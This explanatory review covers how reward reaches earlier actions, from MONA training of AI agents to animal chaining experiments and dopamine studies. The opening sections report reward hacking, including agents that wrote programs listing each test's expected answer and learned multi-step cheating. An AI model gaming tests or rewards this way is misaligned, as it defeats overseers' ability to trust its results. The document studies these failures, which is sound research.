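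Heath replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with approval learned from examples. Two simple classifiers predicted whether an action belonged to intended behaviour or to cheating, and the difference between their predictions served as the approval. The best agent never cheated, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent this weak has little chance to cheat, so the result doesn't yet show that learned approval is safe.

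### What the agent can no longer discover

An agent trained with MONA won't reliably learn a good long-range plan that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. They think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

The MONA paper accepts losing some good plans that the overseer can't understand when the reward may be flawed. A baffling plan that earns a high reward might be brilliant or might exploit the flaw, and the overseer can't tell which. In Go, the reward is exactly what the designers want, so giving up such plans has no benefit. MONA is intended for systems much more capable than those of early 2025, whose cheating, according to the paper, developers could still notice and correct.

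The MONA paper also argues that the method can do better than imitation, because people can recognise good ideas that they wouldn't have had themselves. It proves that if the approval for each action equals the return an expert would go on to earn after it, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. This is one round of the policy improvement used in dynamic programming. The proof assumes that the approval is accurate, but a real overseer can only estimate that return.

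Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that Move 37 was the best example, because Lee took it seriously as soon as he saw it. Filan preferred some of the opening moves that programs have introduced, since players may need to look ten moves ahead to see their point. He suggested training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval, to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Because the true reward in Go is known, this would directly measure how much playing strength is lost when reward is kept from reaching earlier moves.

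Less drastic changes may also help. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), valuing a step by its lowest future reward, as *Stop Summation* proposes, substantially reduces the hacking of process reward models. Under this rule, later rewards still affect earlier steps. MONA can also be changed to count rewards a few steps ahead, which tends to improve performance but increase the risk of cheating. Performance doesn't always improve, however. In a small problem constructed by Farquhar and colleagues, looking one step ahead earns 91 points and looking two steps ahead earns −91.

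### How much of the behaviour came from later rewards

These experiments support the origin claim for a few specific behaviours. In the main comparisons, both agents received the same feedback, so the cheating depended on later rewards reaching earlier steps. In the language tasks, Gemini could already write simple tests and adjust its tone, so reward only had to teach the agents to use one step to prepare for the next.

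Passing reward backward doesn't guarantee that agents will learn such a plan. The team also built an auction game in which two agents could earn more by taking turns to win at very low prices. Agents with ordinary training sometimes tried this and got higher rewards, but they always went back to bidding against each other, as the MONA agents did. The researchers suspect that training was too difficult because the episodes were long and both agents were learning at once.

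MONA agents also behave sensibly over several steps, so multi-step behaviour doesn't always need later rewards to reach earlier actions during training. In Camera Dropbox, however, the agent learned from approval that the researchers had calculated by passing the intended reward backward through the grid. In the loan task, the MONA agent got no credit for putting useful facts in its summary. Lindner thought it probably succeeded because the applications were short enough to repeat almost in full. A task whose early steps need careful preparation would be a harder test.

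An agent can still cheat within one step. In Test-driven Development, some agents wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test, and only the penalty for long code discouraged this. A model could also carry out a multi-step hack because of goals or habits it acquired elsewhere, even if MONA never rewards the preparation.

The language tasks had two steps each, while agents that search websites or edit files may take dozens. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that reward hacking may become more pronounced in longer tasks, but does not test this. Lindner said his team first tried more realistic tasks, but the models of the time explored too poorly for reinforcement learning to work. He expected training on such tasks to be much easier by 2025. For longer tasks, he suggested letting an agent work for an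 hour and judging its approach, instead of waiting a day and judging the result. That period would have to be short enough that the agent couldn't do serious harm before the overseer checked.

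## Can chains of reward explain what animals learn to do?

Developers can repeat a training run with later rewards blocked, as in the MONA experiments. Nobody can rerun an animal's life, but a trainer can decide which of its actions lead to food and in what order it learns them. Trainers have taught animals long sequences of actions this way that no wild animal would perform.

### Building a sequence from its last step

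*Backward Chaining* (Dewey, 2007) describes how to teach a rat a sequence of actions, starting with the last. The rat first learns to press a bar for food. The trainer then makes the bar work only while a green light is on, so the rat learns to press when it sees the light. Because food follows, the light becomes rewarding in itself. Next, the trainer turns on the light only when the rat climbs a ladder, and the rat learns to climb to see the light. The trainer can then make climbing the ladder turn on the light only after a buzzer sounds, and sound the buzzer only when the rat has crawled through a tunnel.

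Each cue along the way is both a reward and a prompt. The light rewards the rat for climbing and prompts it to press the bar. If the light were not rewarding, the rat would soon stop climbing, because climbing never produces food directly. If the light were not also a prompt, the rat would waste time pressing the bar when pressing produced no food.

A rat called Barnabas, shown in a short film, learned a much longer chain. When a light came on, it climbed a spiral staircase, lowered and crossed a drawbridge, climbed a ladder, pulled a toy car towards it by a chain and pedalled the car through a tunnel. It then climbed some stairs, went through a tube, entered a lift, pulled a string to raise a flag, left the lift at the bottom and, when a buzzer sounded, pressed a bar for food. Each of these 11 actions had its own cue. With ten options per step and the same assumptions as for the chain task,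 finding the food once by chance would take about 100 billion attempts, while training from the last step backward would take about 110.

In *The Behavior of Organisms*, Skinner (1938) stated a "Law of Chaining", according to which one response can produce the stimulus for the next. For example, an animal may turn its head and then respond to what it sees. Skinner also trained a rat to pull a string that released a marble, pick up the marble, carry it to a tube, lift it and drop it in. The rat did none of these things at first, so he taught each one by *successive approximations*, rewarding actions that came a little closer to the one he wanted.

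Skinner accepted that a response has to occur before anyone can reward it, much as Roitblat later argued that reward can select actions but not create them. But selection can shift the range of actions an animal produces. If a rat presses a lever with varying force and only the harder presses earn food, its average force rises. Some presses are then harder than any it made before, and the trainer can reward those.

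Evidence collected by Enquist and colleagues contradicts Dewey's claim that backward training is the only way to teach animals arbitrary sequences. Other researchers had taught macaques and pigeons to press keys in a set order by *forward chaining*, which rewards the first step alone, then the first two together, and so on. The number of attempts the animals needed rose roughly in proportion to the length of the sequence, as the chaining model predicts for training in either direction. This only weakly supports the model, because any learner that masters one step at a time would show the same pattern. In one study, only five of the seven pigeons trained this way learned a four-step sequence.

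Whether training starts with the first step or the last seems to matter little for people. In 1965, Cox and Boren taught US Army technicians a 72-action procedure for preparing a missile. Dewey reports that working backward from the last action was no better than starting with the first. He attributes this to people's ability to describe a procedure in words and follow a plan while they practise. In 2011, Sarah Slocum and Jeffrey Tiger taught children sequences of movements in both directions and found no consistent difference. A teacher can also guide a child through steps the child hasn't learned yet, so each practice run ends with the finished task whichever direction is used.

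### Working when food is far away

A cue near the start of a chain predicts food only after a long wait. Experimenters use *chained schedules* to measure how this affects an animal's effort. A pigeon pecks a coloured key, and the first peck after a set time changes the colour and starts the next stage. Only the last stage ends in food.

Lewis Gollub ran such experiments at Harvard in the 1950s, with up to five stages. The pigeons pecked readily near the end of the chain, but in the early stages they took long pauses and pecked much less. When the key stayed the same colour throughout, they pecked more in the early stages, although the wait for food was just as long. Delay alone therefore can't explain why they pecked so little early in the chain. With a separate colour for each stage, the pigeons could learn that the first colour never came just before food. Distinct cues make a chain easier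 to learn, but they also let the animal tell when the reward is still far off.

Edmund Fantino proposed in 1969 that a cue is rewarding to the extent that it shortens the expected wait for food. In a chain of five one-minute stages, the second colour appears with four minutes left, 20 per cent less than the full five, and the fifth appears with one minute left, 80 per cent less. The chaining model's penalty for neutral states also makes early cues less valuable, but it reflects the length of the wait only if longer states have higher penalties.

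### Lashley on fast movements

In *The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior* (1951), the psychologist Karl Lashley argued against the idea that each movement in a sequence triggers the next through the sensations it produces. Skinner had explained throwing a ball this way. Lashley pointed out that a musician's fingers can make 16 strokes a second, or one about every 60 milliseconds. A person takes well over 100 milliseconds to react to a touch or a light, so a pianist plays the next note before the sensation of the last one could prompt it. Lashley had also studied a man who had lost the feeling in his leg after a gunshot wound but could still move it accurately.

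Lashley also made an argument about the order of movements. The words "right" and "tire" use much the same mouth movements in opposite orders, so one movement can't by itself determine which comes next. Something must already represent the whole word. Typing errors in which a later letter appears too early suggest that the brain prepares several parts of a sequence at once.

Lashley's evidence refutes the theory that fast sequences are chains of single movements, each triggered by feedback from the one before. It doesn't count against chains of slower actions, such as climbing a ladder and then responding to a light. Reward could also strengthen a fast sequence as a whole, much as a hierarchical agent learns when to use an option. But the chaining model treats each behaviour as a ready-made unit, so it doesn't explain how an animal puts such a sequence together.

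### The Brelands on instinct

Keller and Marian Breland had worked with Skinner before they set up a business training animals for shows and advertisements. Their 1961 paper *The Misbehavior of Organisms* described some of their failures. They had taught a raccoon to put coins into a box for food. It was slow to let go of a single coin, and when it had two, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box, as a raccoon does when it cleans a crayfish. Pigs that had learned to carry wooden coins to a piggy bank began to drop them, push them along with their snouts and toss them in the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. These habits delayed the food, and they got worse when the animals were hungrier. The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*.

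Instinctive drift shows that reward doesn't attach every action to every cue equally well. This is compatible with conditioned reinforcement and may even depend on it, since the raccoon began to treat the coins like food after they came to predict food.

Enquist and colleagues reproduced the raccoon's behaviour in a simulation. They set β, which controls how strongly value affects choice, to 3 for keeping the token and 1 for everything else. If depositing the token is worth 2 and keeping it is worth 1.3, an animal with β at 1 for both would deposit the token twice as often as it kept it. With β at 3 for keeping, it keeps the token almost seven times as often as it deposits it. This bias has no effect while keeping the token is worth nothing, so the simulated raccoon initially learns the task well and starts to hold on to the token only after the token has gained value.

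The higher β breaks one of the conditions of the in-principle claim, that the learner should favour better actions. Enquist and colleagues suggest that such biases persist because they usually help in the wild, where a raccoon benefits from holding on to food. But they chose this bias to fit a known result, so the simulation shows only that instinctive drift is compatible with chaining. A stronger test would predict the error from the animal's natural behaviour, and an experiment by Jenkins and Moore, published in 1973, comes closer to this. Their pigeons used eating movements to peck at a light that signalled food, and drinking movements to peck at one that signalled water.

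### Chomsky on language

Skinner extended his ideas to human language in *Verbal Behavior* (1957), and the linguist Noam Chomsky published a long and hostile review two years later. Skinner had suggested that properties of a painting might lead someone to say "Dutch". Chomsky replied that the person might just as well say that the painting clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low. If researchers can identify the relevant stimulus only after they hear the response, they can't use the theory to predict what someone will say.

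Chomsky also argued that children learn grammar quickly, without careful training, and can understand sentences they have never heard before. In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon analysed recordings to see what parents reward. The parents' approval depended mainly on whether a child's sentence was true rather than whether it was grammatical. When a girl said of her mother "he a girl", her mother told her that was right.

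These arguments badly damage Skinner's account of language, but they don't concern how a rat learns to find food. They also don't rule out learning grammar from experience. Language models learn to write grammatical sentences in pretraining, before they receive any reward, so their success doesn't support Skinner's account.

### Learning to wait

Enquist and colleagues leave human language aside and build the Brelands' lesson into their theory. They claim that chaining, with help from genetic predispositions, may be enough for most or all nonhuman animals. They tested this combination on two abilities that many researchers attribute to more advanced kinds of thinking.

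One simulation tested self-control. The animal could take a small reward worth 1 immediately, or wait and then take one worth 5. Each neutral state gave a reward of −0.2. If the animal has discovered the small reward but has never waited long enough to get the large one, waiting is worth −0.2 to it and, with the simulation's β of 2, it is 11 times as likely to take the small reward. Occasionally, though, it waits and takes the large reward by chance. The state it reaches by waiting then gains value, and that value reinforces waiting. In the simulation, the animal eventually learned to wait without having to imagine the larger reward.

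Learning to wait from reward can fail if the animal never experiences the benefit of waiting, or can't tell when to wait and when to act. A predisposition to wait makes the animal more likely to discover the benefit. For instance, a cheetah often does better by waiting when it sees prey, but a toad seldom does, so natural selection might give the cheetah a tendency to hold back.

A comparison of many species found that self-control correlates with absolute brain size, but not with brain size relative to the body. Enquist and colleagues note that animals with large brains tend to have large bodies and long lives, which give them more time to learn long sequences. The correlation fits their explanation but can't establish it, because a larger brain might also improve self-control directly.

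### Learning to crack nuts

The other simulation modelled nut cracking by wild chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea. A chimpanzee picks up a nut, places it on a stone anvil, picks up another stone, strikes the nut and eats the kernel. Inoue-Nakamura and Matsuzawa saw inexperienced chimpanzees do about 40 different things with nuts and stones, including kicking the stones and trying to eat unopened nuts. With 40 options at each of five steps, there are about 100 million possible sequences.

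Enquist and colleagues used these observations to make the task easier. On each attempt, the simulated animal had a 1 per cent chance of jumping straight to an open nut, because young chimpanzees sometimes steal one from their mothers. Three-quarters of mistakes left the animal where it was, and the rest sent it back to the start. The animal could not imitate and had no special tendency to choose the right actions. In a typical run, it became proficient after about 1,500 attempts.

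The stolen nuts gave value to the sight of an open nut, and this value then spread to earlier steps. The animal became proficient quite suddenly, over about 100 attempts, although the values of the correct actions had been rising for much longer. This happens because the animal must get all five steps right to succeed. If any mistake ended the attempt, raising the chance of getting each step right from 50 to 90 per cent would raise the chance of completing the sequence from 3 to 59 per cent.

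At one attempt a day, 1,500 attempts take about four years. According to Lind and Jon-And, young chimpanzees took nearly four years to put the five actions together, starting with single actions and gradually producing longer sequences. This match is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the rate of one attempt a day for illustration, and other model settings would change the number of attempts needed. The model also leaves out the time needed to learn to aim and strike. The model does show that reward could produce nut cracking within a chimpanzee's childhood, which supports the feasibility claim. To assess the origin claim, it would help to know whether the steps nearest the food became reliable first in young chimpanzees, as in the simulation.

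### Help from companions

Black rats that feed on pine seeds provide better evidence that starting points matter in nature. A rat has to bite off a pine cone's scales one at a time to reach the seeds. Enquist and colleagues describe experiments by Aisner and Terkel in which rats given only closed cones failed to learn this, even after three months. Some learned when given partly opened cones with exposed seeds. Only young raised by skilled mothers learned consistently. Skilled foster mothers had the same effect, so the young didn't simply inherit the skill. The young first took seeds from the mother, then stole partly opened cones from her, and only later opened whole ones. Chaining predicts this order, though an easier start would help almost any kind of learner.

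Even occasional help can greatly speed up learning. In the chain task with ten options and ten steps, suppose that one attempt in ten starts from a random state and the rest start from the beginning. If one success is enough to learn a step, the learner needs about 6,800 attempts, compared with 11 billion when it always starts from the beginning.

Companions can also lead an animal to a place it would otherwise ignore. Lind and colleagues simulated a young gull that has to approach a food truck and then take a paper bag to get the chips inside. The gull tends to approach other gulls, which are at the truck on a fifth of its visits. By following them, it reaches the bags more often and discovers the chips sooner. The bags gain value, which keeps the gull coming to the truck when no other gulls are there. Without conditioned reinforcement, it would gradually stop coming.

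Researchers could test the simulation's prediction about the order in which gulls learn. A gull learning alone should learn to take the bag before it learns to approach the truck, as in backward training, while a gull learning alongside others should learn to approach the truck first.

Lind and colleagues acknowledge that learners in their model can't copy an unfamiliar sequence immediately after seeing it, but point out that researchers disagree about whether animals can. Animals may depend heavily on others to learn a difficult skill. In field experiments published in 2022, Kathelijne Koops and colleagues left nuts and stones for wild chimpanzees that lived a few kilometres from Bossou but didn't crack nuts, and none of them started to. The result fits the chaining account, in which nut cracking is hardest to learn for animals with nobody to steal open nuts from. It also fits the view that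 chimpanzees learn nut cracking by copying.

### Remembering the order of events

A chain requires little memory, because each action produces the cue for the next. Lind and Jon-And argue that this suits animals, since most are poor at remembering the order of events. In their view, an animal's memory of recent events is a set of fading traces. If a pigeon sees a green light and then a red one, the trace of red is stronger because it is newer. The pigeon can use the difference to distinguish green-red from red-green without storing the order itself. An analysis of over 100 experiments by Lind and two of his regular co-authors supports this view.

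An experiment with zebra finches shows how behaviour based on fading traces can look like knowledge of a rule. The birds learned to respond to the sound sequences ABA and BAB, whose first and last sounds match, but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA, whose first and last sounds differ. When they then heard sequences of four sounds, they treated each one like the training sequence that matched its last three sounds. They responded to ABAB and BABA, even though the first and last sounds differ, and mostly didn't respond to ABBA and BAAB, where they match.

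Lind and Jon-And reinterpret a well-known study of crows in a similar way. Two crows learned to peck brackets on a screen in nested order, as in {()}, and then often produced nested orders with new combinations of brackets. The experimenters concluded that crows can embed one structure in another, an ability that some linguists consider unique to people. Rey and Fagot pointed out that three habits from the training could explain the result. The closing brackets had boxes around them, and the crows had learned not to start with those. They had also learned to follow an opening bracket with its partner and not to peck any bracket twice. After two opening brackets and the partner of the second, only one bracket was left to peck. The experiment therefore didn't demonstrate the ability, though crows may still have it.

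Some animals remember certain things for a very long time. Clark's nutcrackers hide up to 30,000 seeds in a season and can find them months later, but they can't remember the colour of a light for much more than a minute. Enquist and colleagues take this as a sign that evolution tends to add specialised memories instead of improving memory in general.

### Do ravens plan?

Critics of chaining argue that some animals choose actions by considering a future situation. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath tested this with five ravens. The birds had learned to open a box of food by dropping a stone into it. With the box out of sight, the experimenters let them choose between the stone and several useless objects, then brought the box back 15 minutes later. The ravens usually took the stone and then used it. They also did well when the delay was 17 hours, when they had to save a token to exchange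 for food, and when one of the alternatives was a small piece of food they could eat immediately.

Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf replied that the stone had repeatedly led to food during training, while the useless objects had not. A raven might therefore choose the stone because the stone itself had become valuable, without thinking about the box. *What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?* (Johan Lind, 2018) used the chaining model to simulate this study and an earlier one with apes. The simulated animals also chose the useful object, for the same reason that the animal in the self-control simulation learned to wait. Lind concluded that associative learning could account for both studies, but did not rule out other explanations.

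Nicola Clayton's group found behaviour in western scrub-jays that is harder to explain by past reward. The jays spent some mornings in a room where they got breakfast and others in a room where they got none. One evening, they were unexpectedly able to store food in both rooms, and they stored more in the room without breakfast. They had never stored food there before, so reward could not have taught them this. An inherited tendency to store food in places where they have been hungry might explain that result. In a second experiment, however, each room provided a different food at breakfast, and the jays tended to store in each room the food it usually lacked.

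Enquist and colleagues argue that seeing an animal prepare for the future doesn't show how it learned to. A better test offers options that have earned the animal equal reward in the past. Markus Boeckle and colleagues tried this in 2020 with New Caledonian crows that knew how to use different tools on different boxes. A crow saw one of the boxes, chose among several objects five minutes later, and got access to the box ten minutes after that. The crows chose the right tool for the box they had seen, even though other tools had also earned them food.

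A preference for the most valuable tool overall can't explain this, because the right choice depended on the box. The chaining model could explain it only if a memory of the box lasted until the choice and each tool had a separate value for each remembered box. Lind and Jon-And say that memory traces fade within seconds to minutes, so five minutes is near the limit. A delay of several hours between seeing the box and choosing the tool would be a harder test of their account.

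## Does the brain pass reward backward step by step?

Researchers often can't tell from a crow's choice of the right tool alone whether it learned to choose it by chaining or in some other way. They can also look in the brain for the error signal that chaining and TD learning need, which is positive when a step goes better than expected and negative when it goes worse. Many neuroscientists think dopamine neurons carry this signal. These cells lie in the midbrain and release dopamine in other regions, including the striatum, which helps control learned behaviour.

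### The dopamine proposal

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that the firing of dopamine neurons signals the TD error. *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system* (2022) summarises the three observations they relied on, which came from Schultz's recordings in monkeys. The neurons normally fire four or five times a second, and an unexpected reward makes them fire faster. Once a cue reliably comes before the reward, they fire faster at the cue and no longer respond to the reward. If the expected reward doesn't come, they fire more slowly than normal.

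The TD error follows the same pattern in the four-state example. Suppose a tone starts each episode at an unpredictable time, so the value of the moment before it stays at zero. At first every value is zero, so a reward of 1 produces an error of 1. After learning, the fourth state is worth 1, so the reward produces no error. The tone now produces an error of about 0.66, because it moves the animal from a moment worth 0 to a state worth 0.729, and γ is 0.9. If the reward doesn't arrive, the error is −1.

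The match also holds for at least one longer sequence. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013) describes a task with several steps in which reward became more likely towards the end. Monkeys' dopamine responses closely followed the TD error calculated from the sum of all future rewards. Experiments in rats also provide evidence that dopamine signals cause learning. When experimenters used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons just as a reward arrived, imitating a positive error, the rats responded to the cue that preceded the reward with more reward seeking for a long time afterwards.

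### Does the signal travel?

The three observations compare the brain before and after learning. TD learning also predicts what should happen in between, and the prediction depends on the eligibility traces. The table shows the errors in the four-state example, with a learning rate of 0.5.

| | Tone | Leaving first state | Leaving second | Leaving third | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No traces, episode 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
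| No traces, episode 5 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| No traces, episode 8 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Full traces, episode 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Full traces, episode 5 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

Without eligibility traces, the largest prediction error moves gradually back from the reward to the tone. With full traces, a response to the tone appears straight away while the reward still produces one, and no response appears between the two.

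Wei-Xing Pan and colleagues looked for the drift in 2005. They recorded single neurons in rats that were learning that one or two tones came before a drop of sweetened water. Of 11 dopamine neurons they followed during learning, 8 began to respond to the tones. The new responses appeared within a few trials, and from the start, increases in firing came about 74 milliseconds after the tone. At this stage the neurons still responded to the water too, but neurons recorded after many training sessions didn't respond to it when the tones had come first. In Pan's simulations, TD learning without traces produced a drift that the neurons didn't show. TD learning with λ at 0.9 and a low learning rate reproduced the main features of the recordings. Pan and colleagues concluded that the brain probably uses long-lasting eligibility traces.

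Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues (2020), in *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, did find that the dopamine response gradually moved earlier. They gave seven untrained mice an odour for one second, waited two seconds, then gave them water. A fluorescent sensor measured dopamine in the lower part of the striatum. Early in training, dopamine peaked late in the wait for water. The peak then moved towards the odour in every mouse, by an average of about 4 milliseconds per trial. At that rate, it would take 500 trials to move back two seconds. The peak moved faster in trained mice when an odour that had predicted nothing began to predict water. Licking couldn't explain the shift, because licking started later than the dopamine response in many trials and its timing didn't change consistently.

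Amo and colleagues think earlier experiments could easily have missed the drift. In their simulations, TD learning with traces produced only a tiny moving bump, but a slow fluorescent sensor adds up signals over time, which makes the bump easier to see. No drift appeared when they simulated learning from Monte Carlo returns, so the sensor doesn't create one by itself. They also suggest practice may change how an animal learns, for example by lengthening its traces.

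The two results are therefore compatible, because value could move back in small steps while traces carry some of it further back at once. But this also makes each result weaker evidence for TD learning, since adjusting λ lets the theory fit data with or without a visible drift.

An indirect sign of the drift may have been visible earlier. When a cue brought a reward only some of the time, other researchers had seen average firing climb as the time of the reward approached, and had taken this for a signal of uncertainty. In *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) worked out how averaging across trials could produce the climb. Positive errors from rewarded trials and negative errors from unrewarded ones both travel back towards the cue, and they should cancel out. But a neuron that normally fires five times a second can't slow down by more than five, while it can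 speed up by far more. If a positive error adds six spikes a second and an equal negative one removes only one, the average over equal numbers of each is 2.5 spikes a second above normal, and firing seems to climb.

Simple TD models have more trouble explaining how fast the responses change. They predict that the response to the cue grows as the response to the reward shrinks, as the table shows. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* (2017) reports that in the lower striatum of mice, reward responses fell within one session while cue responses took weeks to grow. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023), cue responses grew steadily, but reward responses had not fallen significantly after 800 trials. *Distinct sub-second dopamine signaling in dorsolateral striatum* (2023) found that reward responses declined in the nucleus accumbens, part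 of the lower striatum, but persisted in two areas of the upper striatum. A single TD error sent to the whole brain can't account for all of these results.

### Looking back from the reward

In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that dopamine isn't a TD error at all. In TD learning, the animal looks forward from a cue and predicts what will follow. In their model, called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), the animal waits for a reward and then looks back to see which cues came before it. It learns how often the cue precedes the reward, then uses Bayes' rule to work out how often the reward follows the cue:

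P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose a tone sounded 20 times and came before each of the last ten rewards. Every reward was preceded by the tone, so the first term is 1. There were half as many rewards as tones, so a reward followed half the tones. The model also subtracts how often the cue comes before any given moment, to avoid giving credit to cues just because they are common.

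According to ANCCR, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to learn its causes. Once a cue predicts reward well, it can prompt the animal to learn what causes the cue. ANCCR therefore competes with TD learning but is compatible with the general idea of passing reward backward, since a later reward still changes how the animal treats earlier cues.

In one of Jeong's experiments, mice got drops of sugar water at random times. If dopamine signals a TD error, the dopamine response to the first drops should be as large as it ever gets, because the mouse expects nothing. It should then stay the same, or shrink a little as the mouse comes to expect drops in that place. But the response grew with experience, as ANCCR predicts.

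### Does more practice mean more learning?

The strongest recent evidence for looking back comes from *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), by Burke, Taylor and colleagues, including Jeong and Namboodiri. The team gave thirsty mice a quarter-second tone followed shortly by sugar water. The main groups differed only in the time between trials. The team judged that a mouse had learned when it began to lick after the tone, before the water arrived.

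| Gap between trials | Average number of trials to learn |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 |
| 60 seconds | 94 |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 |

For gaps between rewards of 30 seconds to 10 minutes, mice with gaps ten times longer needed about a tenth as many trials to learn, so every group needed about the same total time. In an hour, mice with 10-minute gaps learned as much from six rewards as others did from 50. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 3.6 trials with 10-minute gaps and 36 with one-minute gaps. The rule did not hold for one-hour gaps, where it predicted learning in 1.3 trials.

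In ANCCR, the rule follows from the need to measure both parts of Bayes' rule over the same past period. The model updates the ratio of rewards to cues continuously, but it updates P(cue | reward) only when a reward arrives. If rewards come a tenth as often, each update has to count ten times as much, or the two parts would cover different periods. TD learning does not require this, and its learning rate can take any value.

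Burke and colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations. Mice with 10-minute gaps got fewer rewards a day, which might have made each one more exciting, but mice that got only six a day at one-minute gaps still learned slowly. Leaving those mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes made no significant difference. Playing other tones between widely spaced trials didn't slow learning either. When the researchers added two drops of chocolate milk between sugar-water rewards, the mice learned in 12 trials, whereas the rule predicted about 27 if every kind of reward counted. The gap between rewards of the same kind seems to matter most.

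They also fitted several models to the behaviour. A standard TD model needed more total training time when trials were further apart, which didn't match the behaviour. Making its learning rate proportional to the time between rewards improved the fit considerably, but ANCCR still fitted better and also reproduced the dopamine responses after learning. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against TD learning with a fixed learning rate, but weaker evidence against TD learning in general, because the brain could adjust its learning rate for some other reason.

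If the rule holds for longer behaviours, the number of attempts is a poor measure of how hard a behaviour is for an animal to learn. Enquist and colleagues' simulation of nut cracking kept the learning rate the same however rarely the animal succeeded, but an animal that succeeds rarely might learn much more from each success. However, Burke's mice had only one cue to learn about and received a reward on every trial, so their results don't show how the rule would work across five steps. The rule also doesn't help an animal that has never succeeded.

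### A test with extra rewards

Another experiment, by Qian and colleagues, favoured TD learning. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026), which defends ANCCR, calls the experiment elegant but disputes its interpretation. Mice first learned that a cue predicted a reward. Some then received extra rewards without warning, while others received them after a different cue. The original cue now came before only some of the rewards, so learning by looking back from a reward should weaken the cue's link to reward equally in both groups.

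The unannounced rewards reduced both licking and dopamine responses to the original cue, but the announced ones didn't. TD learning can explain the difference. If rewards arrive without warning, the time between trials becomes more valuable, so the original cue is less of an improvement. If another cue announces the extra rewards, that cue gains the value instead. This explanation requires a model with suitable states for the time between trials. When the researchers trained neural networks by TD learning, the networks developed similar states without anyone designing them.

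In reply, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that mice may treat two cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable. If so, announced rewards still follow "a cue", and looking back from them protects the original association. Unannounced rewards don't protect it. Both theories can therefore explain the result with an extra assumption, one about how mice represent empty time and the other about how they group cues. An experiment would need to test those assumptions separately to decide between the theories.

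### Passing value back without new experience

Both theories have trouble explaining a dopamine response to a cue that has never been followed by a reward, even after a delay. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* (2016) describes such a case. Rats first learned that one cue came before another, with no reward. The second cue was then paired with a reward, and afterwards the first cue also produced a dopamine response. In ordinary TD learning, the first cue could gain value only if the second cue followed it again after the second had gained value. The researchers concluded that dopamine neurons can use what the animal infers from a model of the world.

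The brain might also replay old experience. Replaying an episode in reverse order would carry some value back to its first state after a single reward, as in the four-state example.

In 2006, David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported brain activity in rats that resembles passing reward backward. They recorded from the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, while rats ran along a track for food. Some cells there fire only when the rat is in a particular place. When a rat stopped at the end of the track, the cells for the places it had just passed fired again in reverse order within a fraction of a second, a pattern called reverse replay. In 2016, Foster's group found that a larger reward at one end of a track increased reverse replay there but did not change the amount of forward replay. We would expect this if reverse replay helps to pass reward backward.

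Yunzhe Liu and colleagues found similar activity in people in 2021, using sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields. Volunteers learned paths through a series of pictures. Several paths shared the same endings, so a reward at the end of one also gave information about the others with that ending. After a reward, the volunteers' brain activity ran backward through paths they had not just taken, with about 160 milliseconds between pictures. More of this replay was associated with better learning about those paths. Neither this study nor the rat studies changed the replay to see whether learning suffered, so they don't prove that replay updates values.

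### When people think backward

People can also plan backward from a goal. A maze on paper is often easier to solve from the exit, because a route traced from the entrance runs into more dead ends. *Why people predict backward or forward* describes six experiments on when people do this. Participants learned which emojis tended to follow which others, then chose actions without feedback to reach emojis worth a large reward. They tended to predict backward when there were more possible endings than beginnings and forward when there were more beginnings than endings, which in each case was the direction that needed fewer predictions.

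The researchers could distinguish backward memory from forward prediction by a characteristic error. Suppose emoji A appears 80 times and leads to the goal 20 times, while emoji B appears 20 times and leads to the goal 10 times. Someone who predicts forward will choose B, because it leads to the goal half the time. Someone who only remembers what came before the goal will choose A, because it preceded 20 of the 30 goals. Bayes' rule corrects this error by dividing by how common each emoji is, but the researchers' backward model omits that step. The experiments show that people can store links from outcomes to what preceded them, but not that reward created those links, since participants learned them before the test and then used them to plan.

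A running estimate of each option's value does not fully explain even simple choices. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 600,000 choices by 862 people. On each trial, a person picked one of four options and won between 1 and 100 points, and the usual payoff of each option changed gradually. The researchers fitted models to most of the participants and tested them on others. The best simple reinforcement learning model keeps one value for each option, corrects it after each reward, lets the values of unchosen options fade, and allows for a habit of repeating or switching choices. It correctly predicted 60.6 per cent of choices, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A general neural network with memory correctly predicted 68.3 per cent.

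To find out what the simple model lacked, Eckstein and colleagues replaced its parts with small neural networks. Allowing any formula for updating a value barely helped, raising accuracy to 60.8 per cent. Letting the update also depend on the other options' values raised it to 65.4 per cent. Adding a separate memory of past rewards and choices closed the gap. For example, people were more likely to stay with an option that had paid 40 points and then 60 than with one that had paid 80 and then 60, as if they expected the rise to continue, whereas a running average favours the second option.

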